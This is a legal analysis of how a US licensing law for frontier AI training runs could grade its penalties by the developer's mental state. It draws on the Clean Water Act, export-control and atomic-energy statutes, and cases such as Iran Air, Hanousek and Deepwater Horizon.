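# Matching Penalties to Mental State for Unlicensed Frontier AI Training

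## Training licenses, mental states and classes of penalty

A training license is a permission that a developer would need before training a powerful artificial intelligence (AI) model. During training, computers adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, using very large amounts of data. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose systems of its day, uses tens of thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, publicly advocated licensing such models in 2023, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS.

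A licensing law must set penalties for training without a license. A single penalty would work badly, because someone might train without a license through an honest arithmetic error or as part of a plan to help a hostile government. Congress has written graded penalties for violations involving water pollution, sensitive exports and nuclear material. Each tier pairs a class of penalty with a mental state, meaning what the violator knew, intended or failed to notice.

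### What a license to train would require

The law would set a compute threshold, an amount of computation above which a training run needs a license. Anyone planning a larger run would have to apply beforehand, describing the run and its safeguards, and could not begin until the regulator granted the license. The penalties would enforce the ban on beginning without one. Unlicensed training means starting or continuing, without a license, a run that requires one.

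Compute is a convenient trigger because a developer can estimate it before the run begins, while nobody can test the abilities of a model that does not exist yet. The estimate is a multiplication:

operations = number of chips × top speed of each chip × share of that speed achieved × running time

Most recent US texts set the compute threshold at 10^26 operations. CSIS traces the use of a high compute threshold to President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds the 10^26 figure in recent state laws and in a federal draft, the Great American AI Act. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports the same figure in a 2025 bill. The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold of 10^25.

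Whether a developer needs a license depends on which training counts toward the threshold, as well as on where the threshold is set. The July draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) counts the original run plus any later fine-tuning (further training on narrower material), reinforcement learning (training by reward) and other substantial modification. Under a licensing law with that definition, a developer could start below the threshold and cross it months later while improving a finished model, so it would need to keep a running total.

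As of early December 2026, no federal or state law in the United States, and no provision of the EU's AI Act, makes a license a condition of training. CSIS compared nine frameworks, among them six US state bills and the EU's code of practice. The duties they share are to write a safety framework, publish it, assess risks and reduce them. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws of this type, as the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports. China's rules concentrate on lawful data, content labels and the protection of minors, and Singapore relies on voluntary frameworks and rules for particular sectors, according to Chee (2026), in *What are the emerging regulations to rein in AI harms?*

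The federal government has moved toward controlling the release of AI models. Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026, set up voluntary testing up to 30 days before a planned release (King & Spalding, *From voluntary engagement to mandatory access*). By October, Conner (2026) was describing the administration's unpublished framework as de facto licensing in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. Formally, the federal approach is still self-regulation, as Duball put it in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* after the September agreement between the president and the largest developers. Most recently under that approach, the developers promised to hire outside safety auditors by December 31 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

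Most of the pending bills also apply only at release. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*), and an earlier Senate bill, S. 2938, prohibits deployment by developers who have not met its duties (text on Congress.wiki). The licenses in the FRONTIER Act are for auditors. The SAFE AI Act would apply earlier, by letting a federal agency set bounds on the inputs to model development.

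The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is the nearest thing to a training license. The sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar), describes a pause on advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules and a review process in place. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, reads this as effectively a permit system.

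Whether a law requires a license for training or for release affects which penalties are appropriate. A company is very unlikely to release a model unknowingly, but it can cross a compute threshold because it underestimated how much compute a training run would use. A law that licenses training will therefore catch some people who did not know they were breaking it.

### The mental states

Lawyers call the mental state that a crime requires *mens rea*, Latin for "guilty mind". The usual American reference is the Model Penal Code, a model statute that the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, completed in 1962. Congress never enacted it, but many states borrowed from it and federal courts often turn to its definitions. It has four levels:

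- Purpose: the person's conscious object is to do the act or bring about the result.
- Knowledge: the person is aware of the relevant facts or, where the offense concerns a result, is practically certain that the result will follow.
- Recklessness: the person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk.
- Negligence: the person is unaware of such a risk but should have been aware of it.

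For recklessness and negligence, the Code also requires a gross deviation from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would behave. Its "negligence" is thus close to what lawyers call gross negligence. Some criminal statutes require only ordinary negligence, which is any failure to take the care a reasonable person would take.

The Code applies these levels to each element of an offense separately. In a training case, the elements would be that the defendant trained a model, that the run exceeded the threshold, and that the defendant held no license. A developer will nearly always know that it is training a model and that it has no license, so the dispute will likely be about the size of the run. A developer is reckless if it sees a real chance that its estimate is too low and the run exceeds the threshold, but trains anyway, and negligent if it never checks.

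Knowledge means awareness of the facts that make the conduct a violation. Awareness of the law is not required, so a developer that knows its run will use 2×10^26 operations acts knowingly even if it has never heard of the license. Deliberate ignorance is unlikely to help, because under the Code a person who is aware of a high probability that a fact exists is treated as knowing it, unless they actually believe the opposite. An executive who orders the compute meter switched off because of what it is about to show would therefore probably still be treated as acting knowingly.

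Of these terms, willfulness varies the most in meaning. The Code treats it as ordinary knowledge, but in the export and atomic energy statutes it means acting while knowing that the conduct is unlawful. The Supreme Court explained the difference in *Bryan v. United States* (1998), which involved a man who sold guns without a federal dealer's license. Prosecutors had to prove that he knew his conduct was unlawful, but not that he knew of the licensing requirement.

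Strict liability is liability for a violation without proof of fault. The Code allows it only for minor offenses that carry no prison term.

Under the Code, proof of a higher mental state also satisfies any lower one, so a prosecutor who fails to prove a knowing violation may still have proved negligence. The same rule applies when a statute omits a level. The Clean Water Act has no tier for recklessness, so a reckless polluter still faces the negligence tier if prosecutors cannot prove knowledge.

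### Penalty classes and what the government must prove

A civil penalty is a sum paid to the government without a criminal conviction. It carries no prison time, though it can be larger than a criminal fine. The government normally has to prove its case by a preponderance of the evidence, which means showing that the violation more likely than not happened. If liability is also strict, the regulator in a training case needs evidence only of the size of the run and the missing license.

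A criminal conviction requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt. The Supreme Court made this a constitutional rule in *In re Winship* (1970), and it covers misdemeanors as well as felonies. Judges generally decline to put a percentage on the standard, but it is far above "more likely than not". If one ambiguous message suggests that an executive had seen the correct compute figure, a civil court might find that she probably knew, while a criminal jury might have to acquit her of a knowing violation on the same evidence.

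In US federal law, a misdemeanor is a crime punishable by at most one year in prison, and a felony is a crime punishable by more. The class depends on the longest term the statute allows, regardless of the sentence the judge gives. The Fifth Amendment entitles a person accused of a federal felony to have a grand jury, a panel of citizens, first decide whether the evidence justifies a charge, while prosecutors can bring a misdemeanor charge on their own authority. A person convicted of a felony also generally loses the right to own a gun and, in many states, the right to vote for some time.

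### The presumption of a guilty mind

When Congress defines a crime without specifying a mental state, courts presume that it meant to require one. The leading case is *Morissette v. United States* (1952). Joe Morissette, a scrap dealer, took about three tons of rusting bomb casings from an Air Force practice range and sold them for $84. He said that he thought the Air Force had abandoned them. The trial judge ruled this belief irrelevant, and the jury convicted him of stealing government property. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction without dissent. Justice Robert Jackson wrote that theft had always required a guilty mind, and that Congress did not remove this requirement by leaving it out of the statute.

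Jackson also described an exception for public welfare offenses, which are breaches of rules on matters such as impure food, drugs, traffic and building safety. These breaches often injure nobody directly but create a danger that the rules exist to prevent. The person in charge can usually avoid them with reasonable care, the penalties are usually small, and a conviction does little harm to a person's reputation. Courts had allowed convictions for these offenses without proof of a guilty mind.

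Unlicensed training resembles these offenses in some respects. The danger lies in what the model might later do, and a company that can pay for a frontier run can also pay someone to count the operations. A long prison term would weaken the comparison. In *Staples v. United States* (1994), a man was charged with possessing an unregistered rifle that could fire automatically, an offense that carried up to ten years in prison. He said he had not known that it could. The statute mentioned no mental state, but the Court required proof that he knew what the rifle could do, partly because owning a rifle is commonly innocent and partly because ten years is a harsh term for an unwitting violation. The Court has not always required such proof when the penalty is severe. In *United States v. Balint* (1922), it required none for drug sales that could bring five years. Still, running a data center is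 at least as innocent on its face as owning a rifle. If a statute set a long prison term for unlicensed training and stated no mental state, a court would probably follow *Staples* and require proof that the developer knew the size of its run.

The presumption that a crime requires a culpable mental state is a rule for reading statutes, and Congress can override it with clear language. It applies to crimes, so it does not rule out a strict-liability civil penalty. A drafter who wants to make careless developers criminally liable should write negligence into the statute, because a court is unlikely to read it in.

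### Three model statutes and one example

Three federal statutes show how Congress has tiered penalties by mental state. The Clean Water Act sets a civil penalty for any violation and creates separate crimes for negligent violations, knowing violations and violations that knowingly endanger people. The Export Control Reform Act sets civil penalties for violations in general and criminal punishment for willful ones. The Atomic Energy Act punishes willful violations of its main licensing rules, with heavier punishment when the violator means to injure the United States or help a foreign nation.

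A single hypothetical case can be used to compare them. A developer trains a model for 60 days without a license, under a law that requires one for runs above 10^26 operations. The run uses 2×10^26 operations and costs $300 million, or $5 million a day. About 100,000 chips would produce that total if each had a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second and ran at about 40% of it. At a steady pace, the run passes 10^26 operations at the end of day 30. All 60 days are still unlicensed because the developer needed approval before starting.

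The developer is a company, so it cannot go to prison. Under federal law, a company is responsible for crimes that its employees commit in the course of their work and at least partly for the company's benefit. Prosecutors can charge the employees as well. In each variant below, the mental state is that of the executive who approved the run.

| Variant | Facts | Mental state |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Engineers count with care and have the result checked, but a hidden fault in the measuring software puts the total below 10^26 | No fault, so only strict liability applies |
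| (b) | The estimate dates from a plan for a much smaller cluster, and nobody repeats it after the company adds chips | Negligence |
| (c) | The executive knows that the run will use 2×10^26 operations but not that the law requires a license | Knowledge |
| (d) | The executive knows the count and knows that training without a license is unlawful | Willfulness |
| (e) | As in (d), and the executive also knows that the run puts people in danger of death or serious injury | Willfulness, with knowledge of the danger |
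| (f) | As in (d), and the executive goes ahead in order to help a hostile state | Willfulness, with a hostile purpose |

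## Civil penalties that need no proof of fault

The lowest tier of the scale is a civil penalty for the violation itself. All three model statutes have such a tier, and under each one the government can impose the penalty without proving what the violator knew. The violator's state of mind still affects the size of the penalty.

### What the government must prove

The Clean Water Act requires a permit to discharge pollutants into protected waters. Its civil penalty, in section 1319(d) of Title 33 of the U.S. Code, applies to any person who violates the act's main requirements or the terms of a permit. The government must show that the defendant discharged a pollutant and either had no permit or violated one. In an unlicensed training case, chip counts, usage logs and electricity records could establish the size of the run without testimony about what the planners believed.

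The Atomic Energy Act's civil penalty, in section 2282 of Title 42, covers violations of the act's licensing provisions and likewise mentions no mental state. Exporters have more often disputed whether such penalties require proof of fault. The leading case is *Iran Air v. Kugelman* (1993), decided by the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court. In August 1985 Iran Air ordered three signal generators, used to test aircraft communications equipment, from Fluke Germany. Fluke Germany had none in stock, so they came from the American manufacturer through a Dutch affiliate. The invoices between the Fluke companies warned that the goods were licensed only for Germany, but Iran Air's invoice did not. A few days later the airline shipped the generators to Iran without the required US license.

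The Commerce Department charged Iran Air five years later. An administrative law judge, an official who hears cases inside an agency, dismissed the charge because the department had not shown that the airline knew of the violation. The department sent the case back to him twice, but he did not change his decision. The under secretary in charge then imposed the maximum penalty of $100,000 and suspended the airline's export privileges.

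The appeals court upheld the finding of liability. The statute had separate subsections for knowing violations, willful violations and civil penalties, and the one on civil penalties mentioned neither knowledge nor willfulness. Judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg found the text unclear and accepted the department's reading because it was reasonable. But she threw out the sanctions because the under secretary had given no reason for imposing the maximum, when the administrative law judge had considered the shipment an inadvertent mistake that deserved a warning at most.

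The Supreme Court ended the deference that decided the case, known as *Chevron* deference, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), but it left earlier rulings based on that deference in place. The current export statute dates from 2018, and the D.C. Circuit upheld strict civil liability under it in *Federal Express Corporation v. United States Department of Commerce* (2022). The department had accused FedEx of helping to ship aircraft parts and equipment to blacklisted buyers 53 times. FedEx's screening software flagged a recipient only if the name exactly matched a name on the government's list, even when the addresses were identical. FedEx settled for $500,000 and later sued to challenge the department's rule.

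FedEx lost mainly because of the statute's text. The 2018 act requires willfulness for criminal penalties, but the next subsection, on civil penalties, does not mention mental state. Congress had also kept the department's existing regulations in force after the department had applied strict liability under them for years. However, the act bars ordinary judicial review of these decisions, so FedEx could win only by showing that the department had plainly defied the statute. The ruling therefore does not establish that strict liability is the best reading of the act.

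A licensing law could state explicitly that its civil penalty applies regardless of the violator's knowledge or care. In his *Iran Air* concurrence, Judge Laurence Silberman described a statute that allowed civil penalties only for willful violations. Under that statute, the Treasury collected $16 million in the 1980s from 38 banking organizations that had failed to report certain currency transactions, although many of them had apparently overlooked a change in the rules.

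### Penalties are separate from compensation

Lawyers also use "strict liability" for a duty to compensate victims without proof of fault. A company that uses explosives, for example, must generally pay for the damage its blasting does to neighbors, however careful it was. The victim must prove an injury and its cause, and receives a sum that reflects the loss. A civil penalty, by contrast, goes to the government and requires no injury.

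The penalty is for training without a license, so a developer would owe it even if it then deleted the model and injured nobody. If a licensed developer's model later injures people, the developer might owe them compensation but not this penalty.

### Setting the amount

The Clean Water Act's text caps the civil penalty at $25,000 per day for each violation. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has raised the cap to $68,445 to adjust for inflation. That cap, set in January 2025, still applies because a government shutdown kept the Bureau of Labor Statistics from publishing the October 2025 consumer price data that the adjustment formula requires (Baker McKenzie, *US Inflation Adjustment for Federal Civil Monetary Penalties Nixed for 2026*, 2026).

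Within the cap, a judge must consider:

- the seriousness of the violation
- any economic benefit the violator gained from it
- any history of such violations
- good-faith efforts to comply
- the economic impact of the penalty on the violator
- other matters as justice may require.

Some judges start from the maximum penalty and reduce it, while others start from the economic benefit and add to it. A polluter's benefit is often the money saved by installing treatment equipment late or not at all. An unlicensed developer would save the cost of the application and its safeguards, but it might gain much more by finishing a model months before its competitors. The water-pollution cap of $68,445 a day would be small by comparison, at about 1.4% of the $5 million that the developer in the running example spends each day.

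The EPA can also impose smaller penalties without first going to court. The statute limits these to $125,000 in total, before adjustment for inflation, and expressly lists the violator's "degree of culpability" among the factors for setting the amount. A court can consider culpability only under good faith or the general reference to justice.

The Atomic Energy Act allows civil penalties of up to $100,000 per violation and treats each day of a continuing violation as a separate one. Adjusted for inflation, the maximum is $372,240 a day. The Energy Department has a lower maximum, $127,973, for breaches of its Part 810 rules on sharing nuclear technology abroad, according to Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Export Controls and Sanctions Regulatory Agencies Increase Civil Monetary Penalties* (2025).

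The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors and materials, has long ranked violations on four levels of severity, with Level I the most serious. Level IV violations are more than minor but normally lead to a notice without a fine. The NRC considers a violation's actual and potential consequences, whether it obstructed the agency's oversight, and whether it was willful, which can raise the level. A company with a good recent record may pay no fine for a Level III violation if it corrects the problem promptly.

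The maximum civil penalty for an export violation is $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, under section 4819(c) of the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*. The fixed amount is now $374,474, according to the *Penalties* page of the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The department can also revoke a violator's license or bar the violator from exporting controlled items. For a company that depends on exports, this can do more harm than the fine.

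The statute lets the department set penalty levels according to culpability. Its rules are in BIS's *Guidance on Charging and Penalty Determinations in Settlement of Administrative Enforcement Cases*. BIS first decides whether a case is "egregious", mostly by asking whether the violation was willful or reckless, how much the company's managers knew and how far the violation harmed national security or foreign policy. It then sets a base penalty, which also depends on whether the company reported the violation itself. For a transaction worth $10 million, the base amounts are:

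| How BIS learned of the violation | Ordinary case | Egregious case |
|---|---|---|
| The company reported it voluntarily | Up to half the transaction value: $5 million | Up to half the statutory maximum: $10 million |
| BIS learned of it another way | Up to the transaction value: $10 million | Up to the statutory maximum: $20 million |

BIS then adjusts the base penalty up or down. A good compliance program, prompt correction, or unusual cooperation can lower it. BIS also considers whether it would probably have granted a license if the company had applied. It counts against the company if it found a significant violation and deliberately didn't disclose it.

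Many cases never reach this calculation. According to the guidance, many violations are isolated or result from carelessness or a good-faith misreading of the rules. BIS frequently closes such cases with a warning letter or no action if there are no aggravating factors. In intermediate cases, it can require training and other compliance measures instead of a fine. The D.C. Circuit noted in the FedEx case that the department considers culpability when setting the penalty, but not when determining liability.

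Before September 2024, the base penalty for an ordinary, self-reported violation could not exceed $125,000, however large the transaction. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that BIS removed the limit because it had found some base penalties too low to deter violations or encourage spending on compliance. According to the Federal Register (2024) notice, BIS also wanted to resolve less serious cases quickly, with lower penalties or none, so that investigators could concentrate on the worst ones.

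The statutory maximum under this formula can be large. In February 2026, Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking equipment, and its Korean subsidiary agreed to pay about $252 million over exports to China, according to Mondaq's *BIS's 2026 Enforcement Agenda Takes Shape* (2026). The penalty was twice the value of the transactions. Mondaq's *Export Enforcement Update* explains that BIS had rejected the view that processing in South Korea turned the equipment into a non-US product, and adds that most settlements are below the maximum. Soon afterward, David Peters, who heads export enforcement at BIS, argued that even the current maximums are too low, according to The Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls, Bigger Fines, Tougher Enforcement*.

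A training run has no sale price, so a licensing law that copied the export formula would need a substitute for transaction value. Computing cost is the obvious choice, since invoices and chip rental prices can establish it. BIS already uses the market value of the goods or the violator's economic benefit when it cannot determine the price of an export. A penalty tied to cost would grow with the run, whereas a fixed daily cap would matter less as runs become more expensive.

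### Who decides, and when a jury must

The Seventh Amendment preserves the right to a jury in "suits at common law", meaning the kinds of cases that English courts of law once heard with juries. *Tull v. United States* (1987) applied that right to civil penalties under the Clean Water Act. The government sued a real estate developer for filling wetlands and asked for more than $22 million in penalties. The trial judge denied him a jury, but the Supreme Court held that he had a right to have one decide whether he had violated the act, because penalties meant to punish were a remedy of the courts of law. The judge could still set the amount. If the same division applied to unlicensed training, a jury would decide whether the run exceeded the threshold, and a judge would weigh the AI developer's good faith when setting the penalty.

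*Tull* concerned a case that the government had brought in court. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court extended the right to a jury trial to some penalties that agencies impose in their own proceedings. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had fined an investment manager for fraud without a jury trial. The Court held that the fine violated the Seventh Amendment, chiefly because it was meant to punish. The Court also noted that securities fraud closely resembles the fraud that courts had long tried before juries.

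Agencies can still decide some cases involving "public rights" without a jury. The Supreme Court has never fully defined the term, but the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) lists immigration, revenue collection and foreign commerce among the historic examples. Agencies may therefore still be able to impose export penalties without a jury. A license for domestic training is further from these examples, though its regulator could argue that the duty is new and has no equivalent at common law.

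The Supreme Court's *FCC v. AT&T, Inc.* (2026), decided on June 4, offers a more secure route. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had ordered AT&T to pay about $57 million and Verizon about $47 million for failing to protect customers' location data. The companies paid, then argued that they had a right to a jury. The Court ruled against them 8–1, reasoning that the FCC's orders did not oblige anyone to pay. A company that refuses incurs no interest or extra penalty, and the FCC cannot hold the unpaid order against it in other proceedings. To collect, the Justice Department must sue within five years and prove the whole case from scratch, with a jury available.

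The EPA's in-house penalties lack most of these features. Unpaid penalties accrue interest and a 20% quarterly surcharge, and when the government sues to collect, the court may not reconsider whether the penalty was valid. These differences, together with *Tull*, make the penalties look vulnerable after *Jarkesy*, so they would be a risky model for a new licensing law.

Copying the FCC's procedure would make enforcement slower. The Congressional Research Service expects that more companies may now refuse to pay and wait for a lawsuit, which the Justice Department may decide not to bring. It suggests that Congress could let a regulator bring its own cases in court, or let the accused company choose between the agency and a court. The delay would matter less for a training run still in progress, because the regulator could ask a judge to order the developer to stop, and such injunctions do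 not require a jury.

### When a civil penalty counts as criminal

If a court finds that a civil penalty is really a criminal punishment, the accused has all the rights of a criminal defendant, including the higher standard of proof. Congress cannot prevent this merely by calling the penalty "civil", but courts seldom overrule that label.

The usual test for whether a penalty is civil or criminal comes from *United States v. Ward* (1980). After oil leaked from an Oklahoma drilling site into a creek, L. O. Ward reported the spill, as the Clean Water Act required. The Coast Guard then imposed a $500 civil penalty. Ward argued that the penalty was criminal and that the government had therefore forced him to incriminate himself. The Supreme Court asked first whether Congress had meant the penalty to be civil, and then whether it was so punitive in purpose or effect that it had to count as criminal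 anyway. The Court required "the clearest proof" on the second question and found that Ward had not provided it.

A licensing law would probably include a similar duty to report a training run that passed the threshold. Individual developers and executives, unlike companies, have a right against self-incrimination, so they could make Ward's argument if the penalty were extreme enough.

*Hudson v. United States* (1997) involved three bankers who had paid civil penalties and accepted a ban from banking. When federal prosecutors later charged them with crimes over the same loans, the bankers argued that this would punish them twice. The Court disagreed after considering, among other things, whether the sanction resembled imprisonment, whether it required a guilty mind and whether it was excessive for its non-punitive purposes. The banking penalties required no proof of fault, since they applied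 to any violation and good faith affected only the amount, and this helped the Court classify them as civil.

A regulator could collect a no-fault penalty soon after discovering a run, and prosecutors could still bring charges later if emails showed that an executive had known its true size. A very large penalty is harder to assess. If Congress labeled a $600 million fine civil, twice the cost of a $300 million run, a court would probably still accept the label because *Ward* requires so much proof to override it. The Constitution also forbids excessive fines, and that limit can apply to civil penalties that partly punish. A huge fine on a blameless developer would be the most likely to violate it.

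### The case of the careful developer

In variant (a) of the running example, a hidden software fault defeats a careful count, so the developer violates the law without being negligent.

The main reason to fine a developer even for an honest mistake is that the regulator never reviewed the training run. A dangerous model is equally dangerous whether a mistake or a lie kept it out of the licensing process. A rule based on fault would also make the government prove carelessness with evidence that is mostly in the developer's possession. It may be hard to tell afterward whether a software fault went unnoticed or whether someone noticed it and left it alone because it was convenient.

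Strict liability also affects decisions that courts are bad at judging. The developer could install a second, independent meter, or apply for a license whenever its estimate came within a factor of three of the threshold, but a court might well find that reasonable care required neither. A developer that pays for every violation has a reason to take such steps whenever they cost less than the penalties they are likely to prevent. The economist Steven Shavell made a similar point about accidents in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). In the FedEx case, the D.C. Circuit relied on the related argument that the government may reasonably place the risk on those who at least have the opportunity to learn what the rules require.

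On the other hand, the developer did everything that could reasonably be asked of it, and it might lose customers and investors if it is publicly found in violation. Developers might also stay far below the threshold to avoid the risk of a fine. That would burden those who want to train just under it, including smaller companies for which an unnecessary license application is expensive.

A fine could also discourage reporting. The developer is likely to be the first, and perhaps the only one, to discover a hidden fault in its own software. If reporting the fault leads to a penalty of many millions of dollars, its lawyers may advise against looking too closely at old runs. The export guidelines halve the base penalty for companies that come forward, but half of a very large penalty may still deter them.

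Strict liability with a wide range of penalties also gives officials wide discretion. In *Iran Air*, the administrative law judge would have given at most a warning, but the under secretary imposed the maximum penalty on the same facts. A developer in variant (a) would depend on the regulator's restraint unless the law limited the fine.

One alternative is to let developers escape liability by proving that they took all reasonable care. The Supreme Court of Canada adopted this defense for many regulatory offenses in *R. v. Sault Ste. Marie* (1978), a pollution case. The defense places the burden of proof on the developer, which has the evidence, and so removes much of the concern that developers will blame software faults when convenient. But a developer with good records would have little reason to leave a margin for error, and an excused violation would not count as a prior one if it happened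 again.

Strict liability with a low maximum penalty for blameless violations seems the better choice for a training license. The regulator would record the violation and could order an independent check of the developer's measurements. A developer that had measured carefully and reported its error promptly would pay little or nothing. Existing practice comes close to this. BIS would probably send a warning letter in variant (a), and a judge applying the Clean Water Act could reduce the penalty for good faith, though some courts read that act as requiring at least a small penalty for every proven violation.

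The low ceiling should apply only while the developer is unaware of the error. If an engineer found the error on day 40 and the company continued training without a license, the remaining 20 days would be a knowing violation.

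## Misdemeanors for negligent violations

A developer that carelessly miscounts its compute is more to blame than one whose careful count is wrong because of a hidden fault. The Clean Water Act treats similar carelessness as a misdemeanor.

### The statute and its penalties

Section 1319(c)(1) of Title 33 of the U.S. Code covers anyone who "negligently violates" the act's main requirements, including the ban on discharging pollutants without a permit. A first offense carries up to one year in prison, a fine of $2,500 to $25,000 per day of violation, or both. The maximums double to two years and $50,000 a day for a negligent violation committed after a conviction. The repeat offense is therefore a felony under the federal definition, although prosecutors still need to prove only negligence.

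A general statute on fines, section 3571 of Title 18, can raise these amounts. For a misdemeanor of this class that does not result in death, it allows a fine of up to $100,000 for an individual and $200,000 for a company, even if the violation lasted a single day. A court can instead impose a fine of up to twice what the offender gained or twice what others lost.

### Ordinary or gross negligence

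The act does not define "negligently". Defendants have argued that a crime should require more than the ordinary carelessness for which people pay damages after an accident. They have asked courts to require gross negligence, following the Model Penal Code.

The leading case concerns an oil pipeline in Alaska. In 1994 Edward Hanousek took charge of a rock-quarrying project beside the White Pass & Yukon Railroad. The pipeline ran within a few feet of the tracks, on an embankment 200 feet above the Skagway River. Before he took over, a contractor had covered about 300 feet of the pipe with railroad ties, sand and gravel, as was customary near heavy machinery. Under Hanousek, the work moved along a 1,000-foot site, and the only further protection was a movable platform for the backhoe. One evening in October, while Hanousek was at home, the backhoe operator drove off the platform to clear fallen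 rocks from the tracks and struck an uncovered section of pipe. Between 1,000 and 5,000 gallons of heating oil reached the river.

A jury convicted Hanousek under the Clean Water Act, and the judge sentenced him to six months in prison, six months in a halfway house and a $5,000 fine. In *United States v. Hanousek* (1999), Judge David Thompson upheld the conviction for the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. He gave "negligently" its everyday meaning of a failure to use reasonable care. Congress had written "gross negligence" in another part of the act, so it could have required that here too. Thompson also rejected the argument that prison for ordinary negligence violates due process. Hanousek knew that a high-pressure pipeline ran beside his work site, which should have alerted him that strict rules probably applied.

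The jury convicted Hanousek for his own conduct. The trial judge had told jurors that Hanousek's negligence, and not merely the operator's, must have caused the spill. The same jury acquitted a company officer, M. Paul Taylor, of the pollution charge.

The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear *Hanousek v. United States* (2000). Justice Clarence Thomas, joined by Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, dissented from that refusal. He objected to the Ninth Circuit's view that the Clean Water Act creates public welfare offenses, the class of regulatory crimes for which courts have relaxed the requirement of a guilty mind. He wrote that the act reaches people who use standard equipment for ordinary industrial work, and that courts should hesitate to expose countless construction workers to criminal liability. Almost everyone in industry knows that rules govern their work, so the Ninth Circuit's reasoning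 could cover nearly any industrial crime. Thomas did not say whether the conviction violated due process.

A training run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars is further from ordinary business than operating a backhoe is. But Thomas's concern would apply more strongly if chips improved enough that routine work crossed a fixed compute threshold.

In the second appellate case, the defendant may not have known where his waste was going. David Ortiz was the only employee of a plant in Grand Junction, Colorado, that recycled aircraft de-icing fluid. He disposed of wastewater down a toilet that emptied into the Colorado River, because the city had overlooked the connections in that area when it separated its sewers from its storm drains. In early May 2002, officials told Ortiz that they had traced a black liquid smelling of onions from the river toward his plant. He flushed more wastewater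 on May 29. On June 6, a test showed where the toilet led, and the city told him to stop using it. Federal agents found the same liquid pouring into the river on June 18.

The jury convicted Ortiz of a negligent discharge on May 29 and a knowing one on June 18. The trial judge threw out the negligence conviction because Ortiz had not known in May that the toilet led to the river. Judge Lucero (2005), in *United States of America v. David Enrique Ortiz*, reinstated it for the Tenth Circuit. A person can be negligent without knowing what will result, and a jury could reasonably find that the officials' warnings would have made a careful person stop. A developer would be in a similar position if its cloud provider warned it that a run was using far more compute than planned. It would be negligent if it kept training without recounting the compute, and it would commit a knowing violation if it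 kept training after a recount had confirmed the problem.

J. Jeffrey Pruett, who ran 28 wastewater plants in Louisiana, also argued for a gross negligence standard because, if ordinary negligence were enough, the crime would be the same as the civil violation. The Fifth Circuit replied in *United States of America v. J. Jeffrey Pruett* (2012) that a civil violation requires no negligence at all. The court had earlier held that the act does not create public welfare offenses, but it considered that holding irrelevant because Congress had expressly made negligence the standard.

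All three appeals courts therefore read the unqualified word "negligently" as ordinary negligence. The legislative history supports this reading. In *Hanousek v. United States*, the government's brief opposing Hanousek's petition, Waxman, Schiffer and Durkee quoted a congressman who told the House in 1972 that the bill allowed criminal charges for "simple negligence". Courts would probably read the same word the same way in a licensing law, so a drafter who wants the narrower crime should write "gross negligence".

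### Deepwater Horizon

The largest prosecutions under the negligence tier followed the explosion of the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in April 2010. The explosion killed 11 workers, and oil flowed into the Gulf of Mexico for 87 days. BP, which owned most of the well, pleaded guilty to 14 counts and agreed to pay $4 billion. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *BP Exploration and Production Inc. Pleads Guilty*, the company admitted that its two senior supervisors on the rig had negligently caused the deaths and the spill.

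One of the 14 counts was a misdemeanor under section 1319(c)(1), for which BP was fined $1.15 billion, according to the Environmental Law Institute's *BP Criminal Plea Agreement Fact Sheet* (2013). BP's fines for 11 felony counts of manslaughter totaled $5.5 million. The act's own maximum of $25,000 a day would have limited the misdemeanor fine to about $2.2 million for the whole spill, but section 3571 allows a fine of twice the loss.

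Transocean, which owned the rig, pleaded guilty to one count under the same tier. It received five years' probation and $400 million in criminal penalties, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Transocean Pleads Guilty, Is Sentenced to Pay $400 Million in Criminal Penalties*. The company admitted that its crew, directed by BP's supervisors, had failed to fully investigate clear signs that oil and gas were entering the well.

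The cases against the two supervisors, Robert Kaluza and Donald Vidrine, went much less well for the government. Prosecutors said the men had botched a "negative pressure test" (Associated Press, 2016), which lowers the pressure in a well to check whether it is sealed. Both men originally faced 22 manslaughter counts. The courts dismissed half of these, and the government dropped the rest in December 2015, leaving only the negligence misdemeanor. Vidrine pleaded guilty that month under an agreement that provided for 10 months' probation, 100 hours of community service and $50,000 in restitution.

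Kaluza went to trial in February 2016, and the jury acquitted him in less than two hours. In closing arguments reported by Insurance Journal (2016), the prosecutor said that Kaluza had ignored a pressure reading that pointed to trouble, and that other people's negligence did not excuse his own. Kaluza's lawyers answered that he was not on duty for the final decisions, that several safety systems had failed, and that he had not known they were out of order. Prosecutors charged only four employees over the disaster, none of them in BP's onshore chain of command for the well, and nobody had gone to jail.

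Juries do not explain their verdicts, and one acquittal cannot show how the next jury will decide. Still, Hanousek was also off duty during the accident, and his jury convicted him. He had left out a customary precaution for months on a project he controlled, whereas Kaluza had misread one test on a rig where much else was going wrong. The compute count for a training run can also depend on many people, since one team buys the chips, another runs the cluster and a third decides how long to train. A company may plead guilty to their combined carelessness while prosecutors struggle to prove any one of them was negligent. Requiring a named officer to approve the compute estimate and keep it current would make it clearer who had to take care.

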